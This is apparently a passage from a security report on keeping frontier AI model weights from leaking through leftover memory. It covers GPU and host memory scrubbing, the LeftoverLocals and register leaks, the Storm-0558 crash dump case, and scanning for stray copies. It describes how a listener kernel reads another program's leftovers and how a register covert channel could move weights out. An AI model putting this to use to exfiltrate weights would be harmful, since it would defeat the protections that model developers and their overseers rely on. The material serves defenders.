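The driver can scrub only memory that a program returns to the driver. Reserving memory through the driver is slow, so PyTorch and similar frameworks use a caching allocator, which keeps freed memory and reuses it for later requests. The allocator doesn't clear a block before reusing it, because the new data will normally overwrite the old. CUDA has a similar built-in allocator that puts memory freed by a process into a pool, and NVIDIA notes that a later request from that process can reuse it.

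Reusing uncleared memory within a process is harmless for an ordinary training job, since all the data belongs to the same owner. It matters if the process serves a secret model and then runs somebody else's code, such as a customer's custom layer or an untested plug-in. The caching allocator may give that code a block that still contains weights, and the driver does not clear the block because it stays within the same process. *Tangram* proposes keeping a released model's parameters in GPU memory, which relies on the same kind of reuse.

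An operator can avoid the problem by ending the process, which returns all its memory to the driver, before running anyone else's code. PyTorch also has a command that returns unused blocks without ending the process, but it leaves any block that is still partly in use and is harder to check.

Simple experiments with freed memory can be misleading. In *Memory cleared after cudaFree*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user describes a program that fills GPU memory, frees it, reserves it again and prints the contents. It printed the old values on Linux and zeros on Windows 10. The Linux result is consistent with NVIDIA's comment, because the user's card, a GeForce GT 525M, is older than GK110. But the test took place within one program, so it can't show whether another user would have seen the data.

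### Host memory

Operating systems have protected host memory in this way for much longer. Linux fills each page with zeros before a program that requests memory can read it. Zhou and colleagues point out that Linux does not clear a page when the previous program frees it. The weights from a finished job can therefore stay in host memory for days on a lightly used machine, though an ordinary program can't read them.

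Software with full control of the node can read weights left in freed host memory, and so can anyone who obtains an unfiltered dump of the whole machine's memory. Linux's `init_on_free` setting, which is normally off, shortens the time the weights remain there by clearing pages as soon as they become free. Linux's configuration notes list a slowdown of 3–5% for most workloads, because the processor has to write to memory it would otherwise have left alone. A job that does most of its work on GPUs would probably slow down less. Administrators have to choose the setting when the machine starts, so they can't turn it on just for a sensitive job.

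Linux's `init_on_free` setting clears memory only when it is freed. Cached checkpoint files and files on a RAM disk both outlive the job, and Linux doesn't count the memory they occupy as free. To free it, an operator has to delete the RAM disk's files and tell Linux to drop its cache. If `init_on_free` is off, the freed pages keep their data.

### Machines handed over without a restart

These protections assume that the same trusted operating system keeps running between jobs. A provider that rents out whole physical servers also gives the customer control of the operating system. A new customer may be able to install a version of Linux that doesn't clear memory before use, and then look through whatever the previous customer left in it.

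A restart may not prevent this. In the tests by Maurice and colleagues, the contents of GPU memory with ECC off survived a restart that did not cut the power. Host memory can also keep its contents if the power stays on. Linux can start a new kernel without running the machine's firmware, which saves several minutes on a large server but skips any memory clearing the firmware would have done.

Cutting the power is the most reliable way to clear memory and needs no special software. Ordinary RAM loses its contents within seconds or minutes at normal temperatures, so the machine should stay off briefly before it restarts. If that is impractical, Linux can have the firmware clear host memory at the next restart, if the firmware supports it, but GPU memory has to be cleared separately.

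A company that reassigns its own nodes is in an easier position, because it controls the operating system throughout. It should still cut the power to a node when the node moves from a team that handles frontier weights to a team that has administrator rights on its machines but no access to those weights.

### What clearing memory costs

Clearing memory takes much less time than overwriting a drive. A modern data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory can write about 3 TB per second. For a server with 2 TB of host memory, 200 GB per second is a reasonable assumption. At those speeds, the times are

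$$\frac{80\ \text{GB}}{3{,}000\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 27\ \text{ms} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2{,}000\ \text{GB}}{200\ \text{GB/s}} = 10\ \text{s}$$

All eight GPUs in a node can clear their memory at once, so clearing eight takes about 27 milliseconds, the same time as one. If 16,384 GPUs sat idle for 10 seconds after a job while host memory was cleared, the operator would lose about 46 GPU-hours. If they sat idle while every node's 30 TB drive was overwritten once, the operator would lose about 27,000 GPU-hours.

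The GPU figure is a lower limit. The forum user with the A10 waited 300–400 milliseconds for 16 GB, or only 40–53 GB per second. At that rate, 80 GB would take 1.5 to 2 seconds. The A10 has slower memory than the GPU used to calculate the lower limit, and part of the delay may have had other causes, so the true figure for a larger GPU is probably between the lower limit and 2 seconds.

Fang, Doroslovački and Venkataramani give a much higher estimate of several seconds or even minutes to erase every page that a program has modified, and they propose a faster method called EraseMe. They focus on GPUs that switch between applications, where the delay could recur at every switch. Even a minute would hardly matter at the end of a training job that runs for hours or days, but serverless providers start and stop models all day, so they have the strongest incentive to turn scrubbing off.

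### Clean-up at the end of a job

Many AI and research clusters use Slurm, an open-source program that decides which job runs on which nodes. Slurm can run a script called an epilog on each node when a job ends, with administrator rights and outside the job itself. The operator has to write this script. For memory, it could do the following:

1. Stop any process that the job left running, because the driver can't release and scrub memory that a process still holds.
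2. Delete the job's files from RAM disks and shared memory.
3. Tell Linux to drop cached files. If other jobs are using the node, this may slow them down briefly but does no other harm.
4. Check that each GPU reports almost no memory in use.

If the epilog reports a failure, Slurm stops sending new jobs to the node until an administrator intervenes. This is useful because a node that failed its clean-up is the most likely to contain weights. An epilog may not run if the node crashes, so it makes sense to repeat the checks in a prolog, the script that runs before the next job.

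An operator might also want to run a program that reserves all the free GPU memory and overwrites it. When Maurice and colleagues tried this and then read the entire memory by another route, they found some of the old data still there. They attributed this to fragmentation, since the driver doesn't guarantee that one program can reserve every free piece of memory. Such a program is useful as a second layer, but the driver's scrubber is better able to reach all of the memory.

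### Testing it with known data

The researchers' method is the best way to check a clean-up procedure, and it uses no real weights. The operator runs a job that fills memory with a known pattern, ends the job, lets the normal clean-up run, and then starts a second job that searches for the pattern.

The pattern should be long enough not to occur by chance. An 80 GB memory contains 20 billion four-byte values, and there are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte values, so a given one would turn up about five times in random data. A 16-byte pattern would practically never turn up. It also helps to include each block's position in the pattern, as Di Pietro and colleagues did in one of their tests, so that a surviving fragment shows which part of memory the clean-up missed.

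A normal exit is the easiest case, so a thorough test would also end the first job by killing the process, crashing it and, where customers use passthrough, destroying the virtual machine while the job is running. The results apply only to the tested combination of GPU, driver and settings, so the operator should repeat the test after each driver update. The ECC results from 2014 show how much one setting can affect the outcome.

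A search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless the same program has found the pattern under the same conditions. The operator can check this by running the program once while the pattern is still in memory, for instance from inside the first job. Even then, the search covers only the memory that the driver gives the second program. Maurice and colleagues found fragments after their clean-up that such a search would have missed. They saw these fragments only because they had administrator rights and could read the GPU's memory directly.

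## LeftoverLocals and what it shows about weights

Scrubbing a GPU's main memory does not clear the small memories on the chip. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that some GPUs left data in workgroup local memory between one kernel and the next, where another program could read it. They named the flaw LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969).

The leftover data did include weights, as RAND suspected, but only in fragments. The researchers used the leak to reconstruct another user's chat with a language model. They did not steal a model, and their method worked because the victim's model was already public.

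### How one kernel reads another's leftovers

Programs that share a GPU usually take turns. One kernel runs until it finishes, and then the GPU starts the next, which may belong to a different user. On the affected GPUs, matrix blocks that the first kernel had copied into local memory were often still there when the second started.

Trail of Bits' 2024 announcement, *LeftoverLocals*, describes a test with two programs. The "writer" fills the GPU's local memory with a known number, such as 123. The "listener" reserves as much local memory as it can and copies the contents to main memory without writing to the local memory first. The part of the listener that runs on the CPU then searches the copy for 123. Both programs repeat this many times, and if the listener reliably finds the number, the GPU is vulnerable.

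The listener needs fewer than ten lines of GPU code and no administrator rights. The leak worked between users of the same Linux server and between Docker containers. It did not work from a web page because WebGPU, the browser standard for GPU computing, zeroes local memory before a kernel can read it.

Vulkan, a widely used standard for programming GPUs, requires its implementations to respect the operating system's separation between programs. Trail of Bits concluded that the leak violated this requirement on several platforms, and knew of no portable test suite that would have caught it.

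### Which GPUs leaked

The announcement mentions tests on 11 devices from seven vendors. The paper, also called *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), lists 14 devices. The lower number may leave out three Arm devices whose results were harder to interpret.

| Vendor | Result of the researchers' tests | Vendor's position at disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak | Affected, still working on a fix |
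| Apple | Leak | Fixed in its newest chips |
| Qualcomm | Leak | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | Only zeros, but Google found the leak on other devices | Driver fix available since December 2023 |
| Arm | Some values other than zero, but not the writer's number | Not affected; the values did not come from another program |
| NVIDIA | Only zeros | Not affected |
| Intel | Only zeros | No response |

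All 14 were consumer devices, such as phones, laptops and desktop graphics cards. The evidence for NVIDIA consists of results from one GeForce RTX 4070 and the company's statement. Trail of Bits suggests that NVIDIA already knew about such leaks from earlier research, which would include the work by Di Pietro and colleagues.

According to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, the researchers believed that AI systems in data centres might also be affected. They were right about AMD. *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), an entry in the vulnerability database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists two AMD data-centre accelerators, the MI300X and MI300A, as affected. AMD has since provided fixes for both.

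### What the demonstration recovered

For the demonstration, the victim chatted with WizardLM 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. It ran in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models, on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. This card has 84 compute units, each with 64 KB (65,536 bytes) of local memory, so one run of the listener could copy

$$84 \times 65{,}536\ \text{bytes} \approx 5.5\ \text{MB}$$

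The researchers treated the model as 33 layers with one matrix multiplication each. If the listener runs after every layer, it collects 33 × 5.5 MB, or about 181 MB, per query.

The researchers first used leaked weights to identify the model, which takes several queries. An attacker can then download the same model from a public site. Next, the researchers looked for the model's output layer, which calculates the next token, a word or piece of a word. In a conference talk with the same title, Sorensen (2024) describes this layer as a matrix of 32,001 × 4,096 weights, which the GPU multiplies by a vector of 4,096 numbers.

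The matrix takes up about 128 MB, more than 20 times the GPU's entire local memory. The vector takes up about 4 KB and fits easily, so the listener could copy all of it. The researchers could then repeat the multiplication with the leaked vector and the downloaded matrix to obtain the token. Doing this for each token reproduced the reply with a few errors. Some words were missing or appeared twice because the listener did not always run at the right moment.

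The researchers modified the victim's copy of llama.cpp. The standard routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector stored partial results, rather than the input vector, in local memory, so they replaced it with a routine they had written. They consider theirs closer to normal practice in optimised GPU code, and think a more complicated calculation would have worked with the original. They did not demonstrate this, so it is uncertain how easily the attack would have worked against an ordinary llama.cpp user at the time.

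The change matters less for weights, because the researchers based their estimate of leaked weights on CLBlast, a separate library that llama.cpp used to multiply one matrix by another, and they did not replace CLBlast.

### Why 80 MB is not a stolen model

About half of the data in local memory after each layer was weights, and the rest was the layer's input. One pass through the model therefore exposed around 80 MB of weights. The model's file stores each weight in little more than 5 bits and is roughly 4.7 GB in size, so the exposed share is

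$$\frac{80\ \text{MB}}{4{,}700\ \text{MB}} \approx 1.7\%$$

Sorensen and Khlaaf state that this is enough to identify an open model but not to reconstruct the whole computation.

The 1.7% figure is rough. If llama.cpp expands the weights to 32-bit numbers before multiplying, 80 MB contains only 20 million of them, or 0.3% of the model. But models of this type have seven large weight matrices in each layer, so a listener that ran after every multiplication might collect up to seven times as much. Even starting from 1.7%, that is still only about 12% of the model.

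On data-centre GPUs, local memory is even smaller relative to the model. An MI300X has 304 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 20 MB in total, and 192 GB of main memory. A complete copy of its local memory would be about 0.01% the size of a full dump of its main memory.

A thief who recovers fragments of an unreleased model has no public copy from which to fill in the missing weights, as there would be for an open model. It would also be harder to tell where the fragments belong. Someone who has the full model can search it for a leaked block to find its position, but the thief would have to infer the layer and position from the timing of the kernels and the way the GPU divides up the work.

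A thief could try to collect more of the weights by listening for longer, since they don't change while the model is being served. If every pass exposed a different 80 MB, 59 passes would cover the whole file. That assumption is very optimistic, because the listener can only copy what is in local memory when a kernel ends, which is typically the last block that each compute unit used. If the GPU always divides up the work in the same way, the same blocks will be left over each time, and the listener will never see the rest of the weights. Prompts of different lengths might change which blocks come last, but it's unclear by how much.

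Sorensen and Khlaaf did not test whether repeated sampling recovers more of the model. Sorensen calls the weights of the output layer "too big to steal", but he is comparing them with the size of local memory at one moment, so the comparison doesn't establish how much someone could collect over a week.

A small set of secret weights, such as a LoRA adaptation of a public model, may be easier to steal. Each matrix in a LoRA pair might hold 4,096 × 16 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the pair takes up 262 KB, less than a twentieth of the RX 7900 XT's local memory, so a listener might find much of it after one kernel. This is an inference from the sizes, and the researchers did not test it. An operator can reduce the risk by merging the added weights into the main model before serving it, which leaves no small matrix to copy.

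### Why clearing the memory was not enough

The obvious fix is to overwrite local memory with zeros after each kernel. Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers for Linux, already did this for AMD GPUs, but the RX 7900 XT still leaked with Mesa installed. The problem was that Mesa used a separate kernel for the clearing, which had to wait in the queue like any other. This allowed the following sequence:

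1. The victim's kernel finishes and leaves data in local memory.
2. The listener's kernel, which is next in the queue, copies the data.
3. Mesa's clearing kernel overwrites local memory, too late.

The GPU therefore must not run another kernel between the computation and the clearing. A test for leftovers could miss this mistake if the listener ran only after the clearing, so the test should run the listener many times while the other program is busy.

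Developers could also protect themselves by clearing local memory at the end of their own kernels. But because nothing reads the zeros, a compiler may remove the instructions that write them. Developers have to mark the memory so that the compiler keeps these instructions, and checking that it did is hard because few tools exist for analysing compiled GPU code. Most AI developers also don't write their own matrix multiplication, so they would have to find and change the relevant kernels in somebody else's highly optimised library.

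### Why nobody would notice

The victim of such a leak had almost no way of detecting it. Reading local memory before writing to it breaks the rules of GPU programming, but the GPU neither checks for this nor logs it. The listener doesn't change the victim's data, and according to Trail of Bits it can run constantly with almost no visible slowdown. Users also could not easily tell whether their programs were exposed, because that depends on whether a kernel deep inside a library uses local memory.

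An operator with affected GPUs therefore can't tell afterwards whether anyone read the leftover data. The best evidence is probably the scheduler's records of which users had programs on the same GPU at the same time. These records can rule out a leak between two users who never shared a GPU, but they can't confirm that one happened.

### What the vendors have fixed

Trail of Bits gave the vendors 125 days before it published, longer than the usual 90. AMD needed more time and, according to the news site SecurityWeek, planned at disclosure to release its fixes in March 2024 and leave them off by default. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* records that the company started releasing them in May. In July 2024, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still listed the system's firmware package as vulnerable, with the fix deferred.

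AMD's fix is an operating mode in which programs take turns on the GPU instead of running in parallel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, the driver enforces these turns and runs a "cleaner shader", a small GPU program that wipes local memory and registers, before the next program starts. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* describes a design in which the GPU's firmware starts this clean-up. That should close the gap in Mesa's approach, because the clean-up no longer waits in a queue alongside other programs' kernels.

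For data-centre accelerators, the fix depends on whether the GPU's users are in separate virtual machines:

| AMD accelerator | Fix between virtual machines | Fix between programs on one system |
|---|---|---|
| MI210 | Host driver and firmware, June 2025 | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| MI250 | Not applicable | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| MI300A | Not applicable | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| MI300X | Host driver, May 2024 | ROCm 6.2.4 |

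The MI210's fix for virtual machines arrived almost 17 months after the disclosure. When AMD last revised its bulletin, in July 2025, it was still aiming to release fixes for some older consumer cards that October.

Even after the update, the mode is off by default, and an administrator has to turn it on. A change to the Linux kernel in May 2025 also made it possible to isolate programs without running the cleaner shader. An operator who wants to prevent this leak should therefore check that both isolation and clearing are on.

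Apple told CERT/CC that its fixes shipped with the M3 and A17 chips. When the researchers repeated their test in January 2024, an older iPad no longer leaked, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked. Sorensen still listed the M2 as unpatched that spring. Qualcomm released a firmware update in January 2024 that fixed some of its devices. Google included fixes for AMD and Qualcomm chips in the ChromeOS versions it released on the day of the disclosure.

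The older Apple and Qualcomm chips matter mostly for the privacy of people who run models on their own devices, since frontier models don't run on phones. A company that installs a secret model on customers' phones has already given every customer a copy of the weights, which is a bigger problem than LeftoverLocals.

### Leftovers in registers

On the day Trail of Bits published its findings, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) of the Technical University of Berlin posted *Whispering Pixels*, a paper on a similar leak. They found that some GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm did not clear their registers before starting a new kernel. The NVIDIA result came from a GeForce RTX 2070. It doesn't contradict NVIDIA's statement that LeftoverLocals did not affect its GPUs, because that statement was about local memory.

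This leak differs from the register leak that Di Pietro and colleagues found in 2013, which exposed another program's main memory (64 KB after two attempts in their example). It is also harder to exploit than LeftoverLocals. High-level GPU code may not be able to read the old values, so the researchers had to modify compiled programs by hand.

How much data remained depended on the vendor. On the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, any value in a register could remain, including weights. Apple's GPU reassigned registers without a visible pattern, so the values were difficult to put back in order. On the NVIDIA card, the researchers could recover only values that the earlier kernel had written to main memory, and only about half of those.

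The NVIDIA result is somewhat reassuring for weights, because a kernel that runs one layer reads the weights but normally writes only the layer's output. If the same holds on data-centre GPUs, the leak would expose a serving model's intermediate results rather than its weights. Training may be different because the kernel that updates the weights writes the new values to main memory. Pustelnik and colleagues did not test this.

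Their attacks target the data that a model processes. In one, they reconstructed part of an image from the first layer of a small image-recognition network. On the Qualcomm phone, they could capture up to 44.4% of that layer's output after a single run. They also report reconstructing the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. These attacks assume that the attacker already has the victim's model or at least knows something about its parameters, so, like LeftoverLocals, they don't show how to obtain a secret model.

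The researchers also used the registers to pass data deliberately from one program to another, at 240.7 megabits (about 30 MB) per second on the NVIDIA card. At that rate, the 4.7 GB model from the LeftoverLocals demonstration could be moved in under three minutes. The sending program must already be able to read the weights, but if it has no network access, a second program on the same GPU could receive them and send them out. An operator who relies on containers to confine untrusted code should not let that code share a GPU with a program that has network access.

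AMD was not among the three vendors in the study, but it assigned the problem its own identifier, CVE-2024-21969. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, last revised in February 2026, recommends the same optional mode as for LeftoverLocals. Imagination Technologies has also disclosed a flaw of this type, in *GPU Register value contents leaked from secure workloads to non-secure world*. Because so many vendors have had similar flaws, it would be unwise to assume that a new AI chip clears its registers and local memory until someone has tested it.

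### The attacker has to share the GPU

LeftoverLocals works only if the attacker's program runs on the same GPU while the victim is using it. Someone who gets the GPU after the job ends can find at most what the last kernel left, which is 5.5 MB on the RX 7900 XT. A core dump or staging file can be read weeks later and may contain the whole model.

This requirement rules out most outsiders in a frontier cluster, where a training or serving job normally has its GPUs to itself. Trail of Bits also thought it unlikely that large cloud providers such as AWS and Azure let customers share a GPU, except with technology that physically partitions it, but could not confirm this because the providers publish too little about their systems. Pustelnik and colleagues note, however, that Google's Kubernetes service lets up to 48 tenants share one GPU, and that Microsoft has built GPU sharing into its virtual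 machine software.

LeftoverLocals is useful mainly to someone who is allowed to run GPU programs on the node that hosts a frontier model but can't read the model's files or memory. On an internal cluster, this could be an employee from another team whose small job shares a GPU with the model. An intruder who has taken over the account that runs the model has little use for the leak, because that account can usually read the staging files and, if the operator has enabled dumps on request, save the GPU's entire main memory.

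The simplest protection is to let only people allowed to see the weights run programs on a GPU while it holds them. On AMD accelerators, an operator who does this can also turn on the isolation mode with little slowdown, because AMD expects it to mainly slow workloads that would otherwise run several programs in parallel. But the mode clears memory between processes, so, like the driver's scrubbing of main memory, it may not protect a secret model from a plug-in that runs inside the same process.

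## Microsoft's missing crash dump and the problem of inventory

Unlike LeftoverLocals, a crash dump leaves a file behind, but its owner may still be unable to establish later whether the file ever existed. Microsoft had this problem after hackers used one of its signing keys to read email at US government agencies. The company first named a crash dump as the probable source of the key, then could not find any dump that contained it. The hackers stole a key, not a model, but the case shows in unusual detail how hard it is to trace an incidental copy years later.

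### An explanation and its correction

In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body that investigated major cyber incidents, links the group to the Chinese government in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

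The group forged login tokens, which tell a server who a user is, and signed them with a key Microsoft had created in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government mailboxes too. The US State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, through an alert its staff had built on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence.

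Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published that September, gave this explanation:

1. In April 2021, the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and left a dump.
2. Microsoft's software removes sensitive data from such dumps, but a race condition, a bug that depends on timing, let the key stay in.
3. Microsoft's systems did not detect the key in the dump.
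4. Staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet.
5. Microsoft's credential scanner, which looks for stray keys and passwords, missed the key there too.
6. Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft had no logs of the group copying the key because it had not kept them long enough, but it called this the most probable way the group had obtained it.

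Microsoft corrected its account in March 2024, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It explained that the race condition affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in it. Microsoft had not prohibited moving dumps out of that environment at the time, but doing so was not standard practice, contrary to what the original text had suggested. The company has since prohibited it. It also acknowledged that its credential scanners had limitations.

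The correction removes the race condition from the second step, so it is unclear how the key would have got past the redaction, and Microsoft offered no other explanation.

### What is established

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Storm-0558 forged tokens with the 2016 key | Established; Microsoft obtained the malware that signed them |
| The group entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer's account | Microsoft reported this to the Board |
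| The 2021 intrusion led to the theft of the key | Hypothesis; Microsoft knows of no other intrusion by the group, but has no direct evidence of a link |
| A crash dump contained the key | Hypothesis; technically possible, but Microsoft has found no such dump |
| The group copied the key from the debugging environment | Hypothesis; no logs |

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft realised soon after publishing the September account that parts of it were inaccurate. Microsoft confirmed this to the Board in November 2023 but did not correct the text for another four months. By then it considered the crash dump theory no more probable than other theories. In the correction, Microsoft still said its "leading hypothesis" was that key material left the secure environment through operational errors and that the group found it in the debugging environment. These positions are compatible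 because the key could have left in some other file, but a customer reading the correction could easily miss the difference.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft was still doing this work and searching its network for other copies of the key.

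Without a dump or logs, Microsoft could not tell whether the key had never been in a dump, whether someone had deleted the dump that contained it, or whether that dump still existed somewhere it had not searched. A list of all dumps, with their locations and deletion dates, could have settled part of this. If it had shown that no dump from the signing system ever left the production network, Microsoft could have dropped the crash dump theory. The Board considers an unexplained key loss far more serious than an explained one, because the company can't know whether it has fixed the weakness.

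### A key compared with a model

A 2,048-bit RSA private key, a common type, typically takes up less than 2 KB. The 16-bit weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up 810 GB, about 400 million times as much. A key doesn't noticeably change the size of a crash dump, but a large share of a model's weights makes the dump unusually large. An operator looking for weights can therefore start with a list of very large files, which would not have helped Microsoft because it was looking for a key.

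Many stored cryptographic keys begin with a standard line of text or have a fixed internal structure, so a scanner can find them without a copy to compare against. But model weights in memory are only numbers, and no sequence of bytes is common to all models.

The biggest difference is that a company can't invalidate stolen weights, as Microsoft did with the stolen key on 24 June 2023. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with that key, so every token that carried its signature had to be a forgery, and this helped Microsoft work out whom the group had targeted. A company also can't see a thief running its weights on other computers. Finding a stray copy before somebody else does is therefore more important with weights.

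### How many copies one piece of data leaves

In two studies, researchers at Stanford University measured how data spreads through a computer. For *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation*, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2004) simulated an entire PC in software and attached a marker to every byte of its memory. To follow a password, they marked it as sensitive when it entered the machine. The simulator then marked any copy a program made of marked data and anything a program calculated from it.

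In one test, a user sent a password to the Apache web server, which passed it to a small Perl program that ignored it. After the program finished, the full password was still in at least eight places: a network buffer, three buffers in Apache, the channel between Apache and Perl, and three buffers in Perl. A program that used the password would almost certainly have made more copies.

The researchers also tracked passwords through the Mozilla browser, the Emacs text editor and Windows 2000, and found leftover copies in each. Searching memory for the password's text would have missed some of them, because the password was also stored as keyboard codes and as codes used by the graphics system on its way from the keyboard to the screen. Emacs also stored it as a series of one-character strings. Weights go through similar changes when a loader converts or rearranges them for the GPU, so a search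 for the bytes of the official file could miss the working copy.

Their second study, *Shredding Your Garbage* (Chow, Pfaff and colleagues, 2005), examined how long such leftovers last. A Linux program filled 64 MB of memory with 20-byte "stamps", each with a serial number and a checksum, and then released the memory. Another program searched all of the machine's memory once a day. The Windows version sent 4 MB of stamps from one process to another, because Windows cleared released program memory when the machine was idle. The researchers ran the test on three machines in everyday use.

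| Time after the program ended | Stamps still in memory |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 2–4 MB |
| 14 days | 23 KB–3 MB |
| 28 days (the Linux server only) | About 7 KB |

Most of the data that lasted on the server was in what the researchers call holes, the parts of a reused memory block that a program doesn't fill. A hole keeps its old contents for as long as the block exists. GPU frameworks that give a program a slightly larger block than it requested could leave the same kind of hole.

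Restarting the machines without cutting the power left most of the memory intact. Cutting the power cleared some machines, but IBM ThinkPad T30 laptops retained many stamps even after 30 seconds without power. An operator who relies on a power cut to clear a node should therefore test how long the power must stay off on that hardware.

In a 23-minute test, the Mozilla browser used each piece of data for 11 seconds on average and released it after 21. When it reused the memory and overwrote the data, it did so after 40 seconds on average, but it never overwrote 14 MB of the 94 MB it released. Chow and colleagues therefore propose clearing memory at every level when a program releases it, which slowed most of the programs they tested by about 1%. They note that this works less well for programs that manage their own pool of memory, as PyTorch does.

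These machines had at most 1 GB of memory, so the figures are weak evidence about a modern node. They also matter more for keys than for whole models, because three megabytes could hold more than a thousand keys but only 0.0004% of the largest Llama 3 model. A node also doesn't have room for eight full copies of a model that size. The finding that does apply to weights is that each piece of software the data passes through can keep its own copy, and the developers of the last piece often don't know about the other copies.

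### Ways to search for stray weights

A company that wants to find weights outside the official store has five main methods, none of which is sufficient alone.

**File hashes.** A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The company calculates one for every official weight file and looks for files elsewhere with the same hash. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, recommends hashing and signing weights to preserve them as evidence, and the same hashes could be used for a search. A match is practically certain to be a copy, but changing a single byte produces a different hash, so the method finds forgotten downloads and staging files but misses every memory dump.

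**Format headers.** A GGUF file, the usual format for running models on personal computers, begins with the letters "GGUF". The safetensors format begins with a number that gives the length of the header, followed by a readable list of the tensors with their types, shapes and positions. A scanner can recognise both even if someone has renamed the file. Four letters are a weak signal in a raw search, however. On a 30 TB drive full of random data, a given four-byte sequence would appear about

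$$\frac{30 \times 10^{12}}{2^{32}} \approx 7{,}000$$

times by chance. Checking only the positions where a file can begin, normally every 4,096 bytes, reduces this to about two. Headers don't help with GPU memory, because the loader has already removed them.

Listing all files above 10 GB outside the official store takes little time because the scanner reads only the file system's records. It is probably the best first step, and it also finds core dumps with unexpected names. It misses small shards, LoRA weights, and anything in swap or deleted files. It can also miss a model that someone has cut into many pieces, unless the scanner adds up the file sizes in each directory.

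A scanner can search for model weights by their byte statistics, even in unlabelled memory. One such statistic is entropy, which measures how unpredictable data is. Compressed and encrypted files are close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, ordinary text is well below it, and weights in BF16, a common 16-bit format, are in between. BF16 weights also alternate between predictable and almost random bytes. One byte of each number contains the sign and most of the exponent, which gives the number's rough size. For positive or negative weights of magnitude 0.001 to 0.1, that byte has only eight possible values. The other byte looks almost random. This pattern doesn't identify whose model it is or distinguish weights from other arrays of numbers in the same format, and 4-bit weights look much more like random data.

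**Samples of known tensors.** The company takes short samples from the official weights and searches for them everywhere else. One 32-byte sample per megabyte of the largest Llama 3 model makes 810,000 samples, or about 26 MB. If 1 GB of the model were scattered over a swap area, the scanner should find around 1,000 of them. Of the five methods, only this one can link a fragment to a particular model. The scanner should use hashes of the samples, because otherwise the company would distribute pieces of the model to every node. It should also leave out samples that occur in many places, such as runs of zeros, and any that match a public model.

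Reading a full 30 TB drive at 5 GB per second takes 100 minutes, the same time it would take to overwrite it. Each node can search its own drive, but this slows down any job that needs the drive at the same time.

### Copies that have changed

| Change to the copy | File hash | Header | Size | Byte statistics | Tensor samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw memory dump of one shard | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the layout is the same |
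| Conversion from 16 to 4 bits | No | Yes, if saved in a known format | Usually | Unreliable | Only with new samples |
| Compression | No | After unpacking | Usually | After unpacking | After unpacking |
| Backup in small encrypted blocks | No | No | No | No | No |
| Checkpoint from another training step | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The table assumes 16-bit weights and a shard of more than 10 GB.

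Splitting a model into shards doesn't change the numbers, so samples usually still match. They stop matching if the loader cuts a matrix into narrow strips or reorders the numbers to suit the GPU. Converting the weights to lower precision also prevents a match, because it changes nearly every byte. The company can handle these cases by taking samples from the memory of a running server and adding a new set each time the format in memory changes.

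Most of the methods do not work on a compressed file until the scanner unpacks it. This matters for dumps from the operating system, which systemd-coredump compresses by default. But lossless compression shrinks typical 16-bit weights by only around 30%, so a compressed copy of a large model is still a large file.

Backup software often cuts files into blocks, stores identical blocks once and encrypts the result, so searching the backup for weights won't work. The company has to search the source before each backup, or exclude the places where dumps and checkpoints collect. Otherwise, restoring a node could bring back a copy that somebody had deliberately deleted.

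Training is the hardest case because the weights change at every step. How much this affects a search depends on the stage of training. Meta reduced the learning rate, which roughly limits how far a weight moves in one step, from 8 × 10⁻⁵ at its peak to 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the largest Llama 3 model. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ apart. At the peak, most weights of that size could change at every step, and the samples would be useless almost immediately. At the low rate, about one in 76 would change, and a sample of 16 weights would survive a step with a probability of

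$$\left(1 - \frac{8 \times 10^{-7}}{6.1 \times 10^{-5}}\right)^{16} \approx 0.81$$

This is a rough estimate, and smaller weights change more often. Still, samples from a recent checkpoint should be enough to recognise a dump made a few steps later, at least towards the end of training, when the model is most valuable.

For older copies, the scanner could compare the numbers themselves and accept small differences. That requires knowing the format and where each number starts, and it is far slower than looking for exact matches. Using this comparison only on data that the byte statistics have already flagged would make sense. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of open problems in the field includes keeping track of model files that change over time.

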